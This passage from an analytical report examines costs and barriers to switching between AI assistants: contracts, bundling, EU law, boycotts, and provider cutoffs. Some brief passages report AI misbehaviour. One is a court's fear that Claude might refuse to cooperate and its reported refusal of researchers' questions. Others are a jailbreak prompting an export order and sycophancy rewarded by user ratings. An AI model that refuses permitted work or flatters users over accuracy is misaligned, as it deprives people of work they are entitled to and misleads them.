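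Permissions don't move with the connections. The parent would have to authorise a new agent to read her email and calendar, and should withdraw the old agent's access. A firm has more to lose. Suppose that after a year of checking, it lets its agent pay invoices of up to €500 without approval. It would be unwise to give a new agent the same freedom on the first day. If the firm has 200 small invoices a month and a member of staff spends two minutes approving each one, switching adds nearly seven hours of work a month until the firm trusts the new agent, and MCP doesn't shorten that period.

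Moving an agent in the middle of a task is riskier still. Lu and colleagues tested how much a model depends on early observations, using 100 artificial records of agents at work. The model always succeeded with the complete record, but almost always failed when they deleted any one of the early observations. A missing observation may matter less in real tasks, but an agent that has spent two days comparing suppliers will have results from many searches and tools, and a short summary could easily omit an important one. The safest course is to let the old agent finish before switching, but a firm whose agent monitors its accounts all year has no natural point at which to do so.

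People can avoid some of these costs by keeping the memory themselves. DTI describes an open-source tool from the company Fabric that runs on the user's computer and turns exported ChatGPT conversations into background information for agents such as OpenClaw. No assistant provider then controls the only usable copy, which may make it easier to leave one. But many people also give OpenClaw their files and passwords, which DTI calls "wildly insecure", and so risk exposing far more than their old conversations.

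## What contracts, bundling and law do to the right to leave

A firm that has copied its files, adapted its prompts and tested a rival's model may still owe its old provider a year of fees. Most of the switching costs described so far come from technology or habit. Contracts and bundles add others, and the companies that offer them decide how large those costs are. European regulators have begun to intervene, mostly by forcing phone and messaging companies to allow rival assistants on their platforms.

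### What a business customer signs

A firm that has promised no minimum spending, such as a small firm that pays by the token, can usually leave easily. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, let a customer end the agreement at any time but require Anthropic to give 30 days' notice. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* let customers without a fixed term leave by deleting their accounts.

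Customers that commit to a period or an amount are less free to leave. Under OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, an order form sets the length of the contract and whether it renews automatically. A customer that wants to leave or buy less at renewal must give notice at least 30 days before the next term starts, and OpenAI may reduce its discount if it buys less. The customer generally can't cancel a minimum commitment. If the contract ends early, the customer immediately owes the rest of that minimum, unless it ended the contract for cause. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's 2026 terms still include non-cancellable minimums.

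In return, the customer gets some protection against the price rises that economists expect after a customer commits. A firm that adds accounts during the term normally pays the same price as for its existing ones, whereas OpenAI can change its public price list with 14 days' notice. But in Farrell and Klemperer's model, a promise about price can backfire if the provider is free to let quality fall, and OpenAI's promises about quality are weaker than those about price. It warrants that the service will match its documentation. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must tell the customer, who then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of leaving.

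Five days is very little time for a firm that would have to rerun its tests on a year of invoices. A new model that performs all the same tasks as the old one, but makes more mistakes with unusual invoices, might not count as a reduction. A customer that left for this reason might also still owe the rest of its minimum, because "for cause" could mean only a serious breach by OpenAI.

OpenAI's agreement gives customers little recourse for wrong answers. OpenAI doesn't guarantee accuracy, and with a few exceptions it limits its liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Disputes go to arbitration. For a customer that gets poor advice, leaving is therefore more practical than suing.

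A departing customer also has reason to copy its data early. It owns its prompts and the model's answers, but OpenAI deletes both within 30 days of the end of the contract, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep them or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing.

### Answers that a firm may not reuse

Suppose the invoice firm has stored 100,000 of a closed model's answers, and its staff have corrected the bad ones. It could use them to train a small open-weight model and run that model itself. This might be the cheapest way to stop depending on the closed provider, but the contract may forbid it.

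OpenAI's agreement bars customers from using its models' answers to develop AI models that compete with its products, with some exceptions. The older *Business Terms* allowed models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer didn't distribute or sell them. A model that sorts invoices would probably have qualified, but a general assistant for the customer's staff probably wouldn't have. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from building a competing product or service, or training competing models, without Anthropic's approval.

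AI companies have a reason for these clauses, since a rival could otherwise copy an expensive model by asking it enough questions. Customers can still use an open model trained by someone else. But the clauses make it more expensive for a customer to build a model good enough to replace the closed one in its own work, which weakens the threat of switching that can hold down the closed model's price.

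### Money already promised to a cloud company

Large firms often commit to spending a certain amount with a cloud company in exchange for a discount. If a firm's ordinary computing doesn't use up that amount, the firm may be able to spend the rest on the cloud company's AI models at no extra cost.

Suppose a firm has promised to spend $1,000,000 with a cloud company this year and gets 10% off its ordinary computing, which comes to $850,000 after the discount. It will owe the other $150,000 even if it buys nothing more. The cloud company sells an AI model that would cost the firm $120,000 a year. Another company sells an equally good one directly for $90,000.

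| The firm's position | Total cost with the cloud company's model | Total cost with the rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 commitment, with $150,000 unspent | $1,000,000 | $1,090,000 |
| No commitment and no discount | about $1,064,000 | about $1,034,000 |
| Commitment reduced to $850,000, with the same discount | $970,000 | $940,000 |

In the first row, the firm would pay $90,000 more in total if it used the lower-priced model. The rival couldn't win the business by cutting its price, because even a price of $1 would increase the firm's total. The cloud company could raise its own price to $150,000 without changing that total.

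Even so, by signing, the firm paid a total of $1,000,000, which is $34,000 less than the lowest total it could have paid without a commitment. At renewal it could pay even less by committing to only $850,000, which would make the rival's model the cheaper choice again. But if the cloud company then withdrew the discount, as OpenAI's agreement allows OpenAI to do, the firm would be back in the second row.

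A commitment to spend money with a cloud company pulls a firm less strongly toward that company's own models when the company also sells other makers' models. For example, a firm with money left to spend at Amazon can spend it on Claude. The commitment then ties the firm to Amazon but much less to any one model, and it puts assistants that Amazon doesn't sell at a disadvantage.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined these agreements in an inquiry into cloud services that ended in July 2025, and did not find that they harmed competition. It was more concerned about fees for moving data out, technical obstacles and Microsoft's software licences. It reported that fewer than 1% of customers switched cloud provider in a year. AI models were a small part of that market, so the finding on commitments may not hold if firms start spending much more on models.

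Smaller buyers can end up in a similar position by paying in advance, for example by buying the credits described in OpenAI's *Service credit terms*. A firm with $5,000 of credit left has a reason to use it up before trying Claude, particularly because OpenAI's fees are generally non-refundable.

A software company's commitment may also affect customers who have made none. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) describes a three-year deal under which ServiceNow, which makes software for running large organisations, builds OpenAI's models into its products. The deal reportedly includes a revenue commitment, and its value depends on how many of ServiceNow's customers use the models. ServiceNow may therefore prefer that they choose OpenAI, even if another model would suit them better.

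### Assistants that come with the office software

In January 2025 Google began to include Gemini in its office software for businesses. It dropped the separate charge for Gemini, about $20 a month per employee, and raised the price of its standard plan by about $2 a month.

Suppose Gemini is worth $25 a month per employee to a firm, and a rival assistant costs $20 and is worth $40. When Gemini cost $20 extra, the firm would have gained $5 from buying Gemini and $20 from buying the rival, so it bought the rival. With Gemini in the bundle, the firm pays the extra $2 whether or not it uses Gemini. Switching to the rival would then add $15 of value but cost another $20, so the firm stays with Gemini.

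The firm now gains $23 per employee instead of $20, but it uses the assistant it likes less, and the better one has lost a customer. If that happens often enough to drive the rival out of business, Google could later charge more.

Households have had less choice about paying for such bundles. Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 plans for individuals and families. In Australia, it raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission took Microsoft to court, alleging that it had led about 2.7 million subscribers to believe they had to accept the higher price or cancel, when they could have kept their old plan, without Copilot, at the old price. According to the regulator, Microsoft showed that option only to people who had started to cancel. Microsoft apologised to subscribers and offered refunds.

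If the allegation is right, this resembles the predicted behavior of companies giving better terms to customers who seem about to leave. However, these subscribers depended mainly on Word, Excel and their stored files, not on Copilot.

### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

An assistant's placement affects search costs as well as switching costs. Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could chat in the app with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta's assistant, as well as smaller ones such as Luzia and Poke, according to Ribera's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). A user could put the same question to two of them without installing anything.

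In October 2025, Meta announced a ban on rival general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp, which it owns. Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into the app, and it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms during the investigation, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* notes. The authority closed its case in June 2026 without deciding whether Meta had broken the law. Teleborsa's *AGCM chiude istruttoria su Meta AI* (2026) explains that the authority had lost its power to act on the matter in April, when the European Commission extended its own case to Italy.

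In March, Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. It offered a free month in May, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. On 9 June the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the pre-October terms, under which access was free. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban. The order was only the second of its kind under the 2003 competition regulation.

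The order is based on a finding that Meta has broken the rules "at first sight", so a final decision could still clear Meta. Meta said it would appeal, and that European companies that pay for WhatsApp's business service would be subsidising OpenAI. Telegraph India's *European Union orders Meta to open WhatsApp to OpenAI* also reports Meta's earlier argument that people can find assistants in app stores, on websites and elsewhere. The Commission published its full decision in October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected the claim that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, as well as Meta's technical reasons for shutting them out. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest.

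Meta's argument is fairly strong for ChatGPT, which most people who want an assistant have heard of and can download in a minute. It is weaker for Luzia or Poke. The complaints to the Commission came from small companies, including the makers of Poke. A user who has never heard of these assistants is unlikely to search an app store for them, but might try one in an app she already uses every day. The order therefore helps most the assistants that are hardest for users to find, although it leaves Meta AI prominent in the app.

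### What an assistant can do on a phone

The maker of a phone's operating system can make rival assistants less useful. Many Android owners can start Gemini by voice and have it act inside other apps, while Google gives other companies' assistants only limited access to these functions. This reduces *w*, the value of the alternative, without changing the cost of moving. A user who tries Claude on her phone and finds that it can't book a taxi may conclude that Claude is a worse assistant, even though the failure is partly due to Android's restrictions.

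In July 2026 the European Commission told Google how to give rivals equal access to 11 Android features under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says that users will be able to start their preferred assistant by voice and let it act in other apps. They should see the changes from July 2027. A companion decision requires Google to share anonymised search data from January 2027, including with chatbots that search the web. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the research institute Bruegel, calls the draft Android rules well targeted because they deal with the functions an assistant needs to work properly on a phone.

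Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul both decisions. In *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), Macfarlanes expects Google to argue that giving other companies deep access would make phones less secure and could expose users' data. That concern is reasonable, because an assistant that can act in a banking app can also do damage there. Google reportedly wants the court to suspend only the data-sharing rules while the case continues. Macfarlanes also notes that the Digital Markets Act doesn't list AI assistants as a separate category, so the Commission can use it to open Android to ChatGPT but has no comparable power over ChatGPT itself.

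In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google in September 2025 from making exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. He had earlier ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A phone maker can now take Google's money to install Gemini and still install ChatGPT beside it. Google may still pay to be the default, but in December Mehta limited these deals to one year. The ruling makes it easier for a rival to appear on a new phone, though it may do little for a user who never changes the default. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

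### Asking people to choose

In September 2026 Britain's CMA proposed that Google show Android and Chrome users a choice of search services when they first use the phone or browser, and prompt them again every year. The list would include AI assistants that meet certain technical and security requirements. The CMA planned to decide by the end of the year.

KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University that wants stronger rules for Google, says most empirical research finds that choice screens alone have not changed market conditions in Europe. This is what one would expect if search costs were the main obstacle, because a list of names makes choosing easier but doesn't help a user find out which assistant handles her health questions better.

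A yearly prompt might work better than a single one, because a user may have tried another assistant at work or on a friend's phone between prompts. Google argues that the CMA's proposals as a whole would tire and irritate people. It proposed a choice during setup, one central setting for changing the default, and a way for rival services to ask users to switch. A central setting would help people who already want to change, but it would do much less for those who have never thought about it, who are the people the yearly prompt is meant to reach.

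Anyone who picked ChatGPT on the CMA's choice screen would be choosing a search service, so Gemini would keep its deeper access to the phone. Apple may be going further without an order. Engadget's *UK competition watchdog wants to give Android and Chrome users more search* mentions reports that Apple's newest systems contain hidden features that would let apps replace the model behind Siri with another, such as Claude.

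### What European law lets people take with them

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to data portability. If the provider of an assistant processes a user's personal data under a contract or with her consent, she can ask for the data she has provided in a machine-readable format, and the provider must normally supply it within a month. She can also have the provider send it directly to another company if that is technically feasible.

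The right to data portability covers a chat history better than an assistant's memory of the user, because the memory can include inferences. Under European regulators' guidance, the data a person has provided includes what she types and what a company observes of her behaviour, but not what the company infers from that data. The parent in the earlier example could export her statement that her child has an allergy. If ChatGPT had inferred from her questions that she worries about money, she could probably not export that inference, although she could use a separate right of access to see it.

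The GDPR also doesn't require a new provider to use the data. Google launched its import tool without offering it in the European Economic Area, where the regulation applies.

Firms have more to gain from the EU's Data Act, whose rules on switching cloud services took effect on 12 September 2025. A provider can't demand more than two months' notice from a customer. It then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. After that, it must keep the customer's data available for at least another 30 days. A firm that gave notice on 1 March could therefore expect to finish switching by the end of May and could still retrieve data in June.

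Until 12 January 2027, the old provider may charge a customer for the move, but no more than the move costs the provider. After that date, it may not charge for the move at all. It may still pass on its costs if the customer keeps both services and transfers data between them, so the law is more generous to customers who leave than to those who multihome.

The switching rules cover "data processing services", a term defined broadly enough to include much of the software that runs on a provider's shared computers. They don't mention AI assistants, but ChatGPT Enterprise and model APIs probably qualify. If they do, a firm that switches could take its prompts and the model's answers, but it would have a weak claim to a model fine-tuned on its invoices, because the law excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. Only companies that rent out basic computing have to help a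 customer get comparable results from the new service. Other providers have to offer open interfaces and usable copies of the data, so the firm would have to adapt its prompts and repeat its tests itself.

The ban on switching charges doesn't cover penalties for ending a contract early. A firm with $150,000 left on a commitment could therefore move its files for free in February 2027 and still have to pay much of the $150,000. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to state explicitly that fixed-term contracts may include such penalties if they are proportionate. The proposal would keep the ban on switching charges but relax some of the other duties for smaller providers and for customised services under older contracts.

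## Cases in which customers left or were cut off

Customers who choose to leave a provider are mostly those who lose least by going. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes can delete it in a moment of anger, but a firm that has committed to a year of spending with OpenAI has more reason to hesitate. Voluntary departures therefore make switching look easier than it is for most customers. When a government or a provider cuts customers off, even those with the most to lose have to switch. Both voluntary departures and cutoffs happened several times in 2025 and 2026.

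### A weekend of deleted apps

In February 2026 Anthropic was negotiating with the US Department of Defense over military use of Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and by the next day OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the department. QuitGPT, a campaign that had begun in January, urged people to cancel ChatGPT in protest.

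The campaign's own totals are the least reliable measure of how many customers left. It first claimed 1.5 million people, then 2.5 million, then 4 million by 19 March. According to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, the 1.5 million included people who had only shared a boycott message or registered on the campaign's website. Rentier Digital's *The #QuitGPT Movement Hit 4 Million. The Real Migration Hasn't Started Yet* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, puts the number of verified pledges at 17,000 when the campaign was claiming 1.5 million, and credits the figure to the news site Cybernews. If that is right, there was about one verified pledge for every ninety people the campaign claimed.

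Deleting an app is better evidence of leaving than signing a pledge. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates by the analytics company Sensor Tower that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on that Saturday as on the day before, and at about three times the previous month's average rate from Saturday to Tuesday. Lee doesn't give the number of people. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, three times that rate for four days would remove 12 users in 1,000 instead of 4, an extra loss of 0.8%.

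The number of Americans who opened the ChatGPT app fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but it was only 2% lower than the week before, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend drop. Worldwide, ChatGPT had 3% more daily users on Monday than on Sunday.

In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto estimates what a much larger boycott would have cost OpenAI. If 10 million of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users left, and one in twenty of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month. Over a year, that would be 0.4% of the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. OpenAI would also save the cost of serving the departing users who had paid nothing.

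The boycotters objected mainly to what the military might do to other people with OpenAI's models, and the agreement was front-page news. Their departure is therefore weak evidence of how users would respond if OpenAI quietly treated them worse.

### The advertisement three weeks earlier

Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that Saturday. A month earlier it had ranked 124th in Apple's American app store. The boycott may not explain the whole climb, because Anthropic had also bought its first Super Bowl advertisement, which mocked ChatGPT for putting advertisements in its answers. *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026) estimates that the advertisement raised Claude's downloads from 62,000 to 225,000 a day. EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%* reports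 that Claude's daily users rose by 11% after the game on 8 February, while those of ChatGPT, which had also advertised, rose by 2.7%.

Paid subscriptions also grew early. Card payments show the steepest rise in new Claude subscribers between late January and the end of February (EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*), and most of that period came before Trump's order. Apptopia (2026), another analytics company, attributes most of Claude's success to a better product and paid campaigns. It points out that the rate at which people abandoned Claude had fallen by 20 percentage points over seven months, which a protest in the last few days could not have caused.

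The protest probably caused most of the jump on the weekend itself. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days, nearly three weeks after the Super Bowl. Downloads of Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by 9%.

Downloads prompted by Anthropic's advertisement may also partly reflect partner choice. OpenAI had just started to show advertisements to people on free plans, and Anthropic was telling them that Claude had none. Someone who switched to avoid advertisements chose a provider by how it treated her, arguably more so than the boycotters did. Download counts don't show how many people switched for that reason and how many were just amused by the advertisement and curious.

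### Who was still paying in June

The research organisation Epoch AI surveyed random samples of American adults with the polling company Ipsos. The share who said they had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. The new users apparently didn't leave within a month. But fewer than a hundred people in each survey used Claude, and the increase is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of services that Epoch AI tested. The first survey also took place just after the boycott weekend, so it doesn't measure use before the boycott.

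The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that, in card payments from a sample of 28 million American consumers, the number of people paying for Claude grew by about 75% between January and mid-May and kept growing after a spike in March. ChatGPT was still better at keeping people who had just signed up.

YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* comes closest to showing who left, because it uses emailed receipts to follow the same people over time, all of them Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025.

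| Paid for in December | People | Still paid for ChatGPT in June |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT only | 40,857 | 80.4% |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 2,439 | 72.5% |

Of the people who had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, 24.7% kept only Claude and 5.0% kept only ChatGPT. One would expect this if multihoming makes leaving easier. But people who bought a second subscription in 2025 may already have been less happy with ChatGPT, and YipitData doesn't claim that Claude caused them to leave. The effect on OpenAI was small. If the people with two subscriptions had kept ChatGPT as often as everyone else, OpenAI would have had 193 more customers among the 43,296 in the sample, less than 0.5%.

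Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) concludes that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's users on phones, although ChatGPT's daily users in the United States had fallen by 12% since the start of the year. It notes that the share of ChatGPT's users who also used Claude rose from 1.4% in January to 3.7% in May. This suggests that many people added Claude without leaving ChatGPT, but it cannot show that few left, because someone who has deleted ChatGPT no longer counts as one of its users.

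People who switched that weekend also found that an alternative can get worse when many choose it at once. Claude had an outage on Monday 2 March. Anthropic may not have been short of computing power, but a provider may not be ready for a million new users even if it can serve a thousand well.

### A customer that made others leave too

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts of up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress, say that defence and intelligence agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. These uses would be much harder to move to another provider than a household's chats.

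Trump gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out. On 3 March Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. By 1 May, nine weeks after Trump's order, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

The Pentagon therefore had no trouble finding willing suppliers, but its agreements with eight companies don't show that it has eight working replacements. How much software the agencies had to rebuild and how well the new models do Claude's old work remain mostly secret. Claude may have been hard to replace for cybersecurity. Seventeen former national security officials told an appeals court in October that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, according to MeriTalk's *Former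 National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The officials were arguing on Anthropic's side, and the Pentagon's interest doesn't prove that no other model would be adequate.

Anthropic challenged both designations but won only one case. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a Californian judge found in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic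 had said that one possible operation would violate its terms. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on 15 October (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The designation still applied in mid-November, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that government contractors who relied on Claude faced legal risk and disruption.

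A customer that leaves normally withdraws only its own spending, but the Pentagon also barred its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work and told some of them to remove it from particular systems. A contractor had to pay for the change even if it had no dispute with Anthropic and thought Claude was the best model for the job. In most models of partner choice, a bad partner suffers only because others prefer someone else, whereas here one large customer partly made that choice for the others.

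Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had a good outside option. Alberto puts its revenue in early March at $20 billion a year, and the contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1% of that. The dispute also attracted new consumers. A smaller company that earned half its income from the Pentagon might have given in. The former officials also worry that other developers will now hesitate to limit how governments use their models.

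Customers left or threatened to leave over the same dispute for opposite reasons. The Pentagon penalised a provider for keeping its limits, while boycotters objected to a deal they thought had too few. How exit affects AI companies' behaviour depends on what the departing customers want and how much they spend.

### When the provider leaves

In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude. Windsurf is an app that let programmers choose among several companies' models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's users could still pay Anthropic themselves and connect Claude to the app. The sale to OpenAI fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained direct access to Claude. The cutoff doesn't fit the usual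 assumption in models of partner choice that a provider wants to keep its customers.

OpenAI also decided to cut off Cursor, a larger app of the same kind, but gave more notice. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November, because it didn't trust Musk's companies to keep to its terms. This gave users 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. But Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that OpenAI also refused to supply new models in the meantime, so programmers who always wanted the newest one would lose out well before November.

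Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic and that he was talking to OpenAI about a solution. But a programmer who used only those models relied on them for all her work. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, she could get around the cut-off by buying access from OpenAI and connecting it to Cursor herself, or by going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. She could also switch to Claude within Cursor, and Anthropic promised to provide more computing power for that.

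Cursor's menu made it easy to switch models, but she was using OpenAI's models through Cursor, and she lost access to them because of who had bought Cursor.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Department of Commerce ordered it to withdraw Fable 5 and the more tightly controlled Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The cause was a disputed jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The order took effect at once (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans. The department lifted the order 18 days later, on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

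Fable 5 came back on different terms. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic would pass blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Subscribers on several plans could use Fable 5 within their normal limits only until 7 July, and would then have to pay for it with credits. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers. A firm that bought the same Claude model from two clouds as a backup would have lost it on both. Having another company's model, or an open-weight model on its own machines, would have protected the firm.

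Most customers probably lost little, because they had used Fable 5 for only three days and could go back to the model they had used the week before. An 18-day cutoff would have been far more serious if the order had applied to a model that firms had built into their software over two years.

Rentier Digital describes a developer who ran an agent for his email and calendar through a $200-a-month Claude subscription. Early in 2026 Anthropic stopped allowing subscriptions to be used that way, and one morning his requests failed. Rebuilding the agent on two cheaper models took days. Twelve lines of code that extracted information from Claude's answers kept running with the new model but produced wrong results, which he didn't notice for three days. By contrast, moving his personal preferences from ChatGPT to Claude with Anthropic's import tool had taken about ninety seconds.

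This is one person's story, on a blog that also offers a "migration kit", but it suggests why a forced move can cost more than a firm would estimate from the hours of work alone. The new arrangement cost only $15 a month, so he may also have been paying too much before, with no strong reason to check until Anthropic forced him to move.

### Complaining instead of leaving

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, people who loved the model could not get it from a rival. Programmers could still use it through the API, but anyone else who wanted it back had to persuade OpenAI to restore it.

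In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways customers respond when a company's product gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can try to change what the company does (voice), for example through a complaint, a petition or a protest. Exit costs the company money, but managers may have to guess why customers left. Voice can show managers exactly what customers dislike, but it takes effort from customers, and managers can ignore it. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, makes people put off leaving and try to improve things first.

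Exit and voice can help or weaken each other. Managers take complaints more seriously from customers who could leave, but if the most demanding customers leave as soon as problems appear, those who remain may not complain much. Hirschman also pointed out that when every company has the same fault, unhappy customers may just move from one to another. Each company then gains about as many customers as it loses, so none has a reason to improve.

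The protesters gave OpenAI detailed reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found that 402 of them (27%) expressed some emotional attachment to GPT-4o. One user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote in Japanese that the old model was like a close friend and that they had cried all morning. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o, learning its quirks and developing prompts that suited it. Many objected to losing the choice of model, whatever they thought of the new one.

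A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,400 posts by subject. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, 11% were about organising the protest, and nearly 10% were about users' rights and how society should govern AI. Other posts discussed how much notice OpenAI had given and whether the replacement was ready. OpenAI could not have learned all this from the number of cancelled subscriptions. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observes that AI companies had mostly judged new models by their test scores and thought much less about what it means to replace someone's companion or working tool.

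OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. They could cancel, and restoring an existing model was a cheap way to keep them. The protest in early 2026 did not prevent the model's final removal from ChatGPT. By OpenAI's count, 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, that was about 900,000 people. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o by then, and Alberto puts their number at roughly 50 million, so its daily users would be nearly 2% of subscribers, still few enough for OpenAI to lose without much damage.

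OpenAI says their complaints did influence later models, but that may not have been good for users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that training a model to respond to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement. A company that listens to attached users could end up making models that people find hard to give up for reasons largely unrelated to how well the models serve them.

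### How much warning people had

| Case | Speed or notice | What customers lost | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott of ChatGPT, 2026 | Minutes to delete the app | Habits and some stored history | People who left; OpenAI lost a little income |
| US government's order on Claude, 2026 | Six months for the Pentagon | Claude in defence systems | Agencies and contractors; Anthropic lost its contract |
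| Windsurf, 2025 | Less than five days | Most direct access to Claude | Windsurf and its users |
| Cursor, 2026 | 76 days, without new models | OpenAI's models as part of the app | Programmers who relied on them |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | None; 18 days under the order | A new model, with older ones still available | All its users |
| GPT-4o, 2025 and 2026 | None, then about two weeks | A familiar manner and prompts that suited it | Attached subscribers |

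A firm might need three months to adapt its prompts to another model, test them on old invoices and approve a new supplier. It could do this within the Pentagon's six months. It would finish two weeks late with Cursor's notice, and would have barely started when Windsurf's ran out. If it had already tested and approved a second supplier's model, a few weeks might be enough.

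## How assistants and their makers treat users who are unlikely to leave

A user's departure does not itself change the model she leaves. It affects later models only if the company notices it, or something connected with it, and acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what that company looks at.

OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers, written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

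Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can become one of these signals. Before a launch, OpenAI also runs A/B tests, in which it gives a small number of users the new version and studies their ratings, preferences and usage. Later, usage helps it decide which models to keep, as it did with GPT-4o.

Locked-in users have little influence on some measures of an assistant's quality, such as how many people return to it. Suppose OpenAI gives an old version to 10,000 people and a new one to another 10,000. In each group, 8,000 people will come back either way. Of the other 2,000, 60% return to the old version and 70% to the new one. The totals are 9,200 and 9,400, and the whole difference comes from people who were free to leave. If the new version served the 8,000 worse, the number of returning users wouldn't show it. Their thumbs-down clicks would, but only for faults they could recognise when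 they read the answer.

### How much of a model's manner comes from ratings

People tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's data on which of two answers people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer they chose, and people sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

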